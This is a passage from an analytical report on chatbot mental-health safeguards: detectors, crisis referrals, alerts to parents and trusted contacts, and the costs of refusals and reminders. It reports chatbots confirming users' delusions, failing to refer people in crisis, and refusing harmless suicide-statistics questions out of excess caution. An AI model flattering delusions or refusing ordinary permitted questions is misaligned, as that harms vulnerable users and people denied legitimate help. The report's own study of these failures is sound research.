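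Supporters of safeguards can reply that they need only a reasonable belief that bad replies sometimes make things worse, not proof of what caused any particular death. An estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a bad reply seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, that would be 120 people a week. That rate is invented, but it shows that even a very small effect could justify a precaution that is easy to add. If the companies hold the best evidence and don't publish it, requiring proof before acting rewards them for withholding it.

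The size of the harm still matters, though, even if it is certain to be above zero. Suppose the true weekly harm, *h*, is a tenth of what supporters assume, while the harm the safeguard adds, *c*, stays the same. In the earlier example, *c* rises from 5% of *h* to 50%, and a safeguard that prevents half the harm does no good on balance. Doubts about causation therefore count most against safeguards that interrupt or refuse large numbers of people, and much less against refusing to discuss suicide methods.

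A related doubt is whether chatbot delusions are new. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* compares them with delusions linked to earlier media, but still recommends detectors for psychotic content that would switch the chatbot to a safer tone. It also recommends less blanket affirmation, encouragement to contact trusted people, fewer humanlike cues in the interface and, in clinical products, a way to reach trained staff.

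### Is an adequate fix far off?

Some retraining is quick. OpenAI released GPT-5, with its penalty for sycophancy, about 15 weeks after the faulty GPT-4o update, and updated GPT-5 Instant to handle distress better about eight weeks after that. If a company could fix the problem in eight weeks, a safeguard preventing a tenth of the harm would justify only about three days of delay, according to the table.

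There is also evidence that some companies are well ahead. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more cautious. Whatever the reason, *T* varies by company, so a safeguard that hardly seems worthwhile at one may be urgent at another.

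The best reply to the claim that retraining is a quick fix is that releasing a retrained model doesn't end the harm. Angel told Frances that teaching a model to disagree on some topics makes it disagree more readily on others, and that such retraining has cut sycophancy by 10% to 100%. He added that no method removes it completely. He guessed that making a commercial chatbot safe and effective for emotional support would take at least 100 engineers, researchers and clinicians and more than $100 million. A leading AI company can afford that, but it is a much larger job than changing one reward signal.

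Tests from the autumn of 2026 support him. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently don't refer people to help. The company Scale AI had 19 clinicians and crisis counselors write 718 realistic conversations and ran them on 25 advanced models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In about 35% of the conversations, the models recognized the distress but offered no useful resources, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*. The models did worse in long exchanges. A missing referral doesn't prove that anyone would have come to harm, and a product may show a helpline notice that its model didn't write. But a year after OpenAI's October 2025 update, advanced models were still omitting a basic step that clinicians expect.

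The result also suggests a remedy that a company could apply without waiting for the next training run. If a model already recognizes the distress, the company doesn't need better detection to attach a referral to the reply.

Whiteside gives another reason why even a short wait can be too long. She says most suicidal crises are brief, and that people in one often don't realize they are unlikely to feel as strongly in a few days or even a few hours. A fix that arrives in eight weeks is fast by the standards of software development, but it would come too late to help someone in danger tonight.

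### What supporters still have to show

The case so far shows that waiting has a downside, but whether a particular safeguard is worth adding depends on *e*, *c* and *d*.

The most encouraging figure for *e* comes from SHIELD, a supervisory system that Ben-Zion and colleagues built from existing language models to watch for unhealthy patterns in conversations with AI companions. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports that SHIELD reduced inappropriate behavior by 50–79% and preserved 95% of appropriate exchanges. Those numbers are close to the strong safeguard's in the calculation, but they measure what the chatbot wrote, and nobody yet knows how much harm to users a 50% drop in bad replies would prevent. The researchers call their system a proof of concept.

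Popular safeguards may be less effective. The AMA, Whiteside and the consumer groups all want chatbots to make clear that they are machines, but *When Compliance Is Not Safety* argues that such reminders don't reliably remove a chatbot's emotional influence on a distressed person. It calls for companies to show, repeatedly and after every major update, that their systems recognize suicide risk and refer people to help. HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026) reported that a Brown University team told chatbots to act as trained therapists, and the team's lead researcher concluded that prompts alone don't make them safe for therapy.

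The added harm, *c*, includes clumsy refusals and also the false sense of security that Whyte himself warns existing safeguards may give people. If parents take a helpline notice as a sign that a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager, the teenager could end up spending more time with it.

Delay, *d*, depends partly on how demanding the safeguard is. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Arthur Kleinman argues that regulators should evaluate AI like any other health care intervention, including for effects such as suicide and psychosis. Alison Darcy describes what it took to come close to that standard at Woebot, a therapy chatbot that reached more than 1.5 million people. The company had a safety committee chaired by an outside physician, a specialist in charge of monitoring, and staff to document and review every incident. It detected no serious adverse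 events. Darcy still supports such oversight, but warns that when it becomes too slow and expensive, companies may feel encouraged to act as if the rules didn't apply to them. Adding a crisis referral takes far less work than Woebot's system did, and a company could do it while legislators are still arguing about the rest.

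## How well interim safeguards catch people at risk

Nobody has directly measured *e*, the share of harm that a safeguard prevents. Researchers have measured intermediate steps: how often a detector flags a person at risk, whether the chatbot's reply then improves, and whether a warning reaches someone who can help. Nearly all of this work uses simulated users or test messages. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, is a rare exception.

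### Classifiers

Every classifier has a threshold, the score above which it flags a message. Lowering the threshold catches more people at risk but also flags more people who are fine. Recall, the share of people at risk who are caught, therefore means little without the rate of false alarms.

General moderation systems look for many kinds of prohibited content, such as hate speech, violence and self-harm. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 258 transcripts of counseling conversations between people, which two of the researchers had labeled by hand. OpenAI's moderation system had a recall of 0.09 in detecting harmful or inappropriate replies by the counselor, compared with 0.03 for Google's ShieldGemma and 0.34 for Meta's Llama Guard.

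Llama Guard's result is less impressive once false alarms are counted. The researchers also calculated balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of harmless cases that a system correctly leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5, and all three systems scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Llama Guard's score implies that it also flagged about a third of the harmless cases. Roughly 90% of its flags were for specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice, and counselors routinely give advice.

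Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, helped somewhat. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a collection of mental health answers. Its recall reached 0.51, so it still missed nearly half of the harmful cases, and its balanced accuracy reached 0.58. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 35% of harmless cases. That is close to Llama Guard's rate, but the fine-tuned model caught more of the harmful cases.

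These figures don't show how often a suicidal ChatGPT user goes unnoticed. The moderation systems look for prohibited content, so they can miss bad counseling that is politely worded. The flags that Adam Raine's parents describe suggest that OpenAI's system can detect open talk of suicide. The low recall matters more when the harm comes from the chatbot's encouragement, as in Allan Brooks's case.

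Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, came closer to testing what a crisis classifier has to do. They built a filter for the health company Verily by giving a language model detailed instructions for recognizing crises. They tested it on 900 simulated crisis messages, covering suicide, self-harm, abuse, psychosis and several other dangers, mixed with 900 ordinary messages about health care. The filter caught 99% of the crises, and OpenAI's moderation system caught 42%. On a second set of 794 messages written by people and centered on suicide and self-harm, the filter caught 98% and OpenAI's system caught 88%.

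Much of the difference between OpenAI's two results probably comes from the categories of risk tested. The system wasn't designed for all the dangers in the simulated set, and its recall there ranged from about 10% for one type of crisis to 92% for another. The Verily filter also had an easy test, since about 91% of the simulated crisis messages stated the risk outright. Eight of the paper's nine authors own equity in Verily.

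Detectors have done worse on dialogues. In *MHDash* (2026), every large language model tested caught only half of the dialogues involving suicide attempts and between 63% and 74% of those involving suicidal thoughts. Fine-tuning alone doesn't make a detector safe to rely on, since a smaller fine-tuned model ranked dialogues by severity fairly well but labeled none of the severe ones as severe.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks chatbot replies against four rules decided by two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology. One rule requires a crisis resource whenever someone mentions self-harm. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the message and the reply, a text search checks for the emergency numbers 988 and 911, and fixed rules decide the outcome. If an answer is uncertain, the system assumes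 the dangerous one. This caution led to false crisis alarms 48.1% of the time, compared with 28.4% when the same model judged the conversation directly.

The judging model marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one. When the researchers asked it directly whether a resource was present, it correctly found one in 54 of those 55 replies. The model could find the resource but didn't use that information when judging, so a company that tests only detection may miss failures in judging.

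### False alarms among 800 million users

An estimated 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users (0.15%) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with 90% recall would find 1.08 million of them and miss 120,000. Its false-alarm rate determines how many of the other 798.8 million users it would also flag.

| False-alarm rate | People wrongly flagged | Total people flagged | Precision |
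| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7.99 million | 9.07 million | About 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.80 million | 1.88 million | About 57% |

Precision equals *pr*/(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of people at risk, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Because *p* is tiny, precision depends far more on *f* than on *r*. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 12% to 13%.

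The same formula shows what the results from Nelson and colleagues would mean for a population in which 0.15% are at risk.

| Detector and test set | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 0.15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verily filter, simulated messages | 99% | 0.8% | 16% |
| OpenAI moderation, simulated messages | 42% | 0.1% | 39% |
| Verily filter, human-written messages | 98% | 14% | 1% |
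| OpenAI moderation, human-written messages | 88% | 10% | 1% |

The 39% precision figure is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm among 900 messages. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.6%, which is also consistent with the data, precision would be under 10%. The 1% figures are probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because the human-written messages all concerned mental health and would be harder for a detector to classify than a request for a recipe. Nelson and colleagues concluded that even the best detectors would raise too many false alarms to work without human oversight.

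Most classifiers judge individual messages, but a company needs to know which users are at risk. If a user sends 50 messages a week and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of users who aren't at risk, or nearly 40 million people, will set off at least one. In practice false alarms would cluster among certain users, such as novelists and nurses, so they would affect fewer people, some of them repeatedly. Having several messages from the same person also makes it easier to detect risk. A classifier that catches 42% of revealing messages has about an 80% chance of catching at least one of three, if its mistakes are independent.

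The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to each alarm. Showing a helpline notice to millions of people who don't need it costs little money, though it can annoy them. Human review is much harder to scale. If each review took five minutes, 9.07 million alarms a week would require about 19,000 full-time reviewers, and 1.88 million would require about 3,900. A company that wants a person to check every case must raise its threshold for an alarm or limit the service to some of its users, and either choice leaves more people at risk undetected.

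A second automated check can improve precision. If it keeps 95% of the true cases and discards 90% of the false alarms, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would reach a precision of about 56%, while its recall would fall from 90% to 85.5%. Real systems would gain less, because two models often make the same mistakes.

### Instructions added to the model

Developers can also change a chatbot's reply by adding instructions, either permanently in the system prompt or only when a detector flags a risk. This works quickly because it uses abilities the model already has, but the model still has to apply them at the right moment. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models do this when a distressed person also holds a delusion.

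Researchers collected 40 published cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusions and recombined their details to create 30 fictional users. Some believed the chatbot was sentient or godlike, some depended on it emotionally, and some believed they had received a spiritual revelation. A language model played each user through a 16-turn conversation that moved from casual talk to mild and then moderate distress. In the last four turns, the user mentioned self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone else. Each conversation had a matching version in which the same user showed the same distress without the delusion.

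In all, the researchers produced 4,200 conversations with six models. Another language model scored each reply on whether it confirmed the delusion, enabled harm, or directed the user to professional, medical or social support. Its safety scores agreed well with those of human raters.

In conversations without the delusion, every model confirmed false beliefs in fewer than 6% of turns. With the delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 5%, but Llama-3.3-70B confirmed them in 41% of turns and the three smaller open-weight models in 53% to 61%. The delusion also made some models less likely to suggest help during the dangerous last four turns. In those turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested help at least once in 66% of the ordinary conversations but in only 22% of the delusional ones. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%.

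When asked to rate the user's distress in those last turns, the models rated it at least moderate in 88% to 99% of delusional turns, almost as often as without the delusion. The weaker models detected the distress but still went along with the user's story.

The researchers then compared eight ways of producing a reply. They used only the four open-weight models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve.

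| What the model did before replying | Main result |
| --- | --- |
| Followed a minimal system prompt | Baseline for comparison |
| Assessed the user's distress | Enabled less harm in ordinary conversations, but the gain disappeared under delusional framing |
| Assessed whether the user was delusional | Improvement in delusional conversations was not statistically significant |
| Wrote guidance for its own reply | Did not suggest help more often |
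| Assessed distress and wrote guidance | Enabled less harm and suggested help more often, but did not significantly reduce confirmation of delusions |
| Assessed delusion and wrote guidance | Significantly reduced confirmation of delusions |
| Summarized the conversation | Suggested help less often and tended to confirm delusions more |
| Followed a permanent safety prompt | Suggested help more often, but did not significantly reduce confirmation of delusions |

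Testing safeguards only on ordinary distress can be misleading. In conversations without a delusion, an instruction to assess distress cut the odds of a more harmful rating to 0.36 times the baseline. Delusional framing multiplied that figure by 2.69, bringing it to about 0.97, or almost no improvement.

Assessing delusion and adding guidance appeared to work better than the minimal prompt, but didn't close the gap between delusional and ordinary conversations. With the minimal prompt, the odds that a model would suggest help were 0.43 times as high in delusional conversations as in matching ordinary ones. With the assessment and guidance, the ratio was about 0.71, but that gain could be due to chance. The method also depended on models recognizing delusions, which some did badly. OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that contained none.

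The comparison between instructions isn't perfectly controlled, because the simulated user responds to each reply and the conversations soon diverge. The conversations also last only sixteen turns, far fewer than Brooks exchanged with ChatGPT over three weeks. Still, the models that most needed better instructions were often the worst at applying them, and the choice of model mattered more than the instruction.

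Results are more encouraging for suicidal thoughts and threats to others. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) combined a classifier with added instructions. The classifier reads each new message along with the conversation so far. If it detects possible danger, a second model checks whether the user was exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or describing something in the past. If the danger still seems real, the system gives the chatbot guidance drawn from clinical protocols, and the chatbot writes the reply.

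The team tested this on 662 conversations with simulated users. Five licensed psychologists rated the replies without knowing which conversations had the safeguard. The system's recall was 92% and its false-alarm rate was 15%. With the safeguard, the estimated chance of a proper response to danger rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B. This means inadequate or excessive responses became about 69% and 83% less common, respectively.

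The safeguard's 15% false-alarm rate is tolerable because an alarm only changes how the chatbot replies, and the safeguard barely increased excessive responses. The same rate would be unworkable if a reviewer had to check every alarm. The improvement for GPT-5-chat is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. Nobody has shown that the gains would carry over to real users, and nine of the ten authors work at Sword Health, a digital health company. Areias and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate despite instructions in the system prompt, even after the system had detected a suicide risk.

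### Alerts to other people

Some people tell a chatbot things they hide from everyone else. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 in early 2025, left nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Her mother, quoted in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, said that Sophie's family, best friend and therapist did not know how bad things were. An alert could have given someone close to her information they had no other way to get.

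OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a safeguard that adults have been able to set up since May 2026. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

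The announcement gives no figures on how many people at risk the system finds or what happens after an alert. The system also applies only to people who sign up, which excludes anyone without a trusted friend and may exclude those determined to hide their despair. Any process of this kind also loses people at every step. In an invented example, if 10% of users at risk enroll, the monitoring finds 60% of those, reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases, and 70% of the contacts respond in time, the alert would bring timely help to less than 4% of the people at risk.

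Parental alerts for linked teenage accounts work similarly. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, OpenAI may contact emergency services if it can't reach a parent and sees a credible risk of imminent harm.

The most detailed independent test of these alerts appeared on October 7, 2026, in *ChatGPT for Teens*, published by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that evaluates media and technology for families. The product of the same name, announced on August 18, is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that OpenAI applies to accounts it believes belong to teenagers. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

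To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers who talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of the accounts produced an alert.

Two older accounts did produce alerts. On one, testers used 990 prompts over several weeks before the launch, including 541 that child psychiatrists had judged in advance to call for a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other account produced two alerts after the launch, both within an hour of the testers raising the topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seemed to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's messages were. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for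 homework could disclose a crisis without a parent receiving an alert.

OpenAI disputed this. Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) quotes the company's statement that most of the testing may have been completed before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI argued that, if so, the tests couldn't establish whether the alerts worked as designed. It had told the institute that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it later added this to a help page. Engadget reported that OpenAI also said a technical problem may have caused delays.

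The institute replied that, before testing, it had confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a feature can be launched but not yet active on a newly linked account. A stronger reply is that some test accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. The institute didn't say how many accounts this applied to, but it stood by its interpretation.

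The lack of alerts on those longer-linked accounts is evidence that the system misses people. The claim about accumulated history is weaker, because an account with weeks of sensitive conversations is also likely to have been linked for longer, and the test can't separate the effect of history from that of time since linking. Someone could settle this by linking new accounts, waiting several days and then running the same conversations. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links accounts because a child is in trouble that evening might reasonably believe the alerts are already working.

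The institute's other main result, on crisis referrals, didn't depend on linking accounts. The psychiatrists judged that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis response. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to those prompts before the launch and in 23% afterward.

| ChatGPT's response to prompts that warranted a crisis response | Before launch | After launch |
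| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a hotline, all topics | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Named a hotline, depression | 63% | 3% |
| Named a hotline, psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Named a hotline, substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource, all topics | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult, all topics | 87% | 94% |

The 23% figure understates how well ChatGPT handled suicide, because it also covers problems for which ChatGPT usually suggested a doctor or a parent instead of a hotline. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted one, so part of the problem was that it referred people who didn't need it. But it named no hotline for nearly a quarter of the suicide and self-harm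 prompts, which is a serious failure for a product advertised to parents as safer.

The comparison doesn't prove that the teen mode caused the decline. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. Earlier tests by Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots gave good answers in short exchanges but failed in longer conversations, so results for individual prompts may be too favorable.

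OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute. This assessment shows little of the leniency that such funding would normally lead readers to suspect. The Los Angeles Times reports in *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* that OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media has an interest on the other side, because it sponsored Adam's Law, which OpenAI also endorsed. The California law is named after Adam Raine and takes effect in July 2027. The institute says ChatGPT failed tests tied to the law's requirements on referrals, parental alerts and age checks.

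Faster alerts are possible, at least in smaller products. Common Sense Media found that similar disclosures in some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. The group's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that apps with licensed human professionals were safer, while the popular therapy app Wysa missed warning signs. Staffing such a service for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be much harder.

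### From detecting risk to preventing harm

A detector can work without preventing harm, as the Raine case suggests if the family's account is right. To prevent harm, a safeguard has to reach the conversation, change what happens next, and help the person by doing so. *e* is roughly the product of the success rates at these three steps.

Systems that detect danger and then guide the reply have the best results. The system from Areias and colleagues removed about 70% to 80% of poor responses in simulations, and the SHIELD system removed 50% to 79%. If better replies averted half the harm that poor ones would have caused, *e* would be about 0.25 to 0.4. The figure of one half is a guess, and performance with real users could easily be worse.

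Most simpler safeguards probably do less. ChatGPT already names a hotline in most replies about suicide, so adding another notice may change little. Alerts can matter a great deal to the people they reach, but they cover few users. Added instructions failed most often on the models that handled delusions worst.

The evidence therefore supports values of *e* from near zero to about 0.4, with most safeguards now in use probably below 0.25. If *e* is 0.4 and side effects equal 5% of the original harm, a safeguard would justify delaying a training fix due in 26 weeks by up to 14 weeks.

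## What safeguards cost the people they are meant to protect

Researchers have measured *c*, the harm a safeguard adds, no more directly than *e*. They have counted the harmless questions that cautious chatbots leave unanswered, and they have asked small groups of people how a refusal felt. They haven't followed users for long enough to learn whether a safeguard left anyone worse off. Because most of a detector's alarms can be false, many of the people a safeguard harms may never have been at risk.

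Some costs come from poor design, and a better version would avoid them. Others would remain in any safeguard of the same kind.

| Possible cost | Evidence so far | What better design could avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless questions go unanswered | Tests of chatbot replies | Most of it |
| A referral or refusal breaks off the conversation | Small surveys and interviews | Most of it |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human cause distress | Argument without an experiment | Possibly some, through timing and wording |
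| A different model takes over | Public complaints | The secrecy, but not the switch |
| People confide less, or the wrong person finds out | Interviews and conjecture | Some, by letting users choose whom to alert |

### Harmless questions that go unanswered

The clearest measurement comes from *Beyond Simulations*, which compared the mental health chatbot Ash with six general-purpose models on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had already rated by risk. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The researchers asked each question 100 times, and a language model judged whether the replies were direct, meaning they gave the information requested. A direct reply to a question about how many Americans die by suicide each year gives the number, while a less direct one might ask what prompted the question.

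| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct replies, Ash | Direct replies, three GPT-5 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 5% | 100% |
| Low | 27% | 89–93% |
| Medium | 18% | 62–69% |
| High | 0% | 34–79% |
| Very high | Under 1% | 0–14% |

The person asking for a statistic may be a student, or someone trying to understand a relative's death. They can find the number elsewhere in seconds, so not getting it from the chatbot matters little. Having an ordinary question treated as a symptom could matter more. Someone who asked to find out whether the subject was safe to raise might then drop it, although the study didn't test that.

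Ash's makers have reasons to accept the loss. People who ask a mental health app about suicide are probably more likely to be asking about themselves than people who ask a general chatbot, and a counselor might well ask the same question. Ash's caution also helped on a separate set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, where the danger was greater. It gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% to 44% for the GPT-5 models.

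*Beyond Simulations* leaves open whether Ash adjusts its caution to the risk, follows a conservative policy or avoids the subject indiscriminately. Ash answered the safest questions less often than the medium-risk ones, which suggests that it does not adjust its caution to the risk, at least when the risk is low. But only nine of the 30 questions fall into the two lowest risk categories, so one or two oddly worded questions could explain the difference.

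The researchers tested Ash without its separate classifier or crisis banner, so the caution came from its training. Strictly, the resulting loss doesn't belong in *c*. But a company that wrote the same caution into a system prompt would probably cause the same loss, so neither kind of remedy automatically avoids it.

Trained caution may also get in the way of therapy exercises. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and learn to tolerate it. The models tended to steer the patient's attention back to the present, offer false reassurance or insert crisis resources mid-exercise, any of which can interrupt the process that makes the treatment work. Three language models scored the replies at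 0.91 or higher for acknowledging what the patient had said, but in the most severe scenarios three of the four tested models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness.

No patients took part, so the evidence doesn't fully support the word "harmful" in the title. Suhas BN and colleagues blame safety training, but a model can also break a treatment protocol because it never learned the protocol. There is also good reason for a chatbot alone with a severely distressed person to be more careful than a therapist who can see the patient. The result matters most for products that claim to deliver these treatments, while for ChatGPT, stopping the exercise may be the right choice.

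### Referrals and refusals that break off a conversation

People in crisis often don't act on a referral, and some resent it. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis (*Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 2025). None reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline," then went to sleep.

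More encouragingly, 20% of the survey's respondents sought professional care after the chat, and 18% talked to someone they knew. But the researchers recruited people through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America, nearly 80% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. One person's frustration shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

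In a separate study, *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. Across both groups, people rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favorably than the immediate ones (3.49). The researchers drew their examples from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to post complaints than praise, so typical refusals may be somewhat better than these ratings suggest.

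Users' views varied widely around the averages, and 16 follow-up interviews help explain why. One user felt ashamed when the chatbot implied that she had raised something inappropriate. Another mentioned that one drink now tired him more than several had when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. A third was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, and the same advice would be much less useful to someone with no care nearby.

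The professionals generally defended referrals, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will take anything else a chatbot writes. But one thought that a reply containing only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were hanging up, and another that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. Similarly, John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Hepburn in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that the usual reply to a suicidal user amounts to "Don’t talk to me, go somewhere else."

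With newer chatbots, a referral doesn't have to end the conversation. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at the start, but they behaved very differently after the first refusal. The table shows how often each behavior appeared in three of the chatbots' replies to refusals.

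| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to keep talking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini repeated the referral and did little else. Claude kept engaging with the user but almost never urged outside help while the user kept refusing it. After the user changed the subject, Claude recommended help again in 76% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna both kept engaging and urged outside help while the user refused it, so the abruptness users complain about is a fault of particular designs.

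Dropping the referral also has a drawback. The chatbots that dropped it sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen the dependence that a referral should counter. In all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions, the newer version dropped the referral sooner. They couldn't tell why, and nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They also tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product may add.

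Even Luna rarely asked what was stopping the user from getting help. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of replies that urged outside help included such a question. The answer could change the advice. For example, one user Tang and colleagues interviewed avoided the 988 crisis line because it had once checked her location and because a call can bring the police to the door. Repeating the number would not help her, but suggesting she talk to a friend might.

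Ash separates crisis referrals from the conversation. When its classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot can keep talking, for example about a suicidal period that is long past. In one real conversation in *Beyond Simulations*, Ash calmed a user who had wanted to self-harm, and the user wrote afterward that the urge had passed. The researchers still counted the conversation as a failure because Ash gave no crisis resources, although the user had received them a week earlier. That rule is sensible for an audit, because a company could otherwise excuse almost any omission by pointing to a good outcome. But a model trained to satisfy the rule may insert a hotline number into a conversation that was already helping.

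### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Policies in New York and California require chatbots to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. In their Undark article, Singh and Garofalo also ask for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single notice. The theory is that people will become less dependent on a chatbot if they remember that it can't feel anything for them.

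Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media and technology researcher at Michigan State University, dispute that theory in a February 2026 opinion paper. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning. In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companion was a machine and became attached anyway. People often confide in a chatbot because they expect a machine not to judge or tease them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Reminders could therefore strengthen the attachment they are meant to weaken. WUWM, a Milwaukee public radio station, reports a further worry that reminders could encourage intimate disclosures without the protection people have when talking to a doctor or lawyer.

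Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could cause distress. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may make an isolated person lonelier if the chatbot is their only support. At worst, they fear, a user might come to see death as a way of joining the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed a wish to do so in a final message.

If users already know that they are talking to a machine, it isn't obvious why a reminder should hurt them. Presumably a familiar fact can still be painful when it comes up at a bad moment. But if reminders affect some people enough to hurt them, they may also affect others enough to make them step back, as lawmakers hope.

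Laestadius and Campos-Castillo report no experiment of their own. According to Michigan State University (2026), they urge researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Without such results, both the harm and the benefit of reminders remain conjecture. One useful trial would randomly assign users to get no reminders, reminders at fixed intervals, or reminders only when the conversation is calm, and then compare their loneliness and time spent with other people a month later.

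Laestadius's objection also concerns only people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot is conscious or is a licensed therapist may need to hear the truth even if it hurts. Laestadius wants researchers to work out when chatbots should pause their reminders, but a rule that requires reminders at fixed intervals leaves companies little room to pause them.

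### Switching models without asking

OpenAI first announced that its router would switch models when users showed acute distress. By the end of September 2025, it was testing a version that might also switch when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics," according to a post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted the wider scope and reported that users could find out about a switch only by asking the chatbot which model was active.

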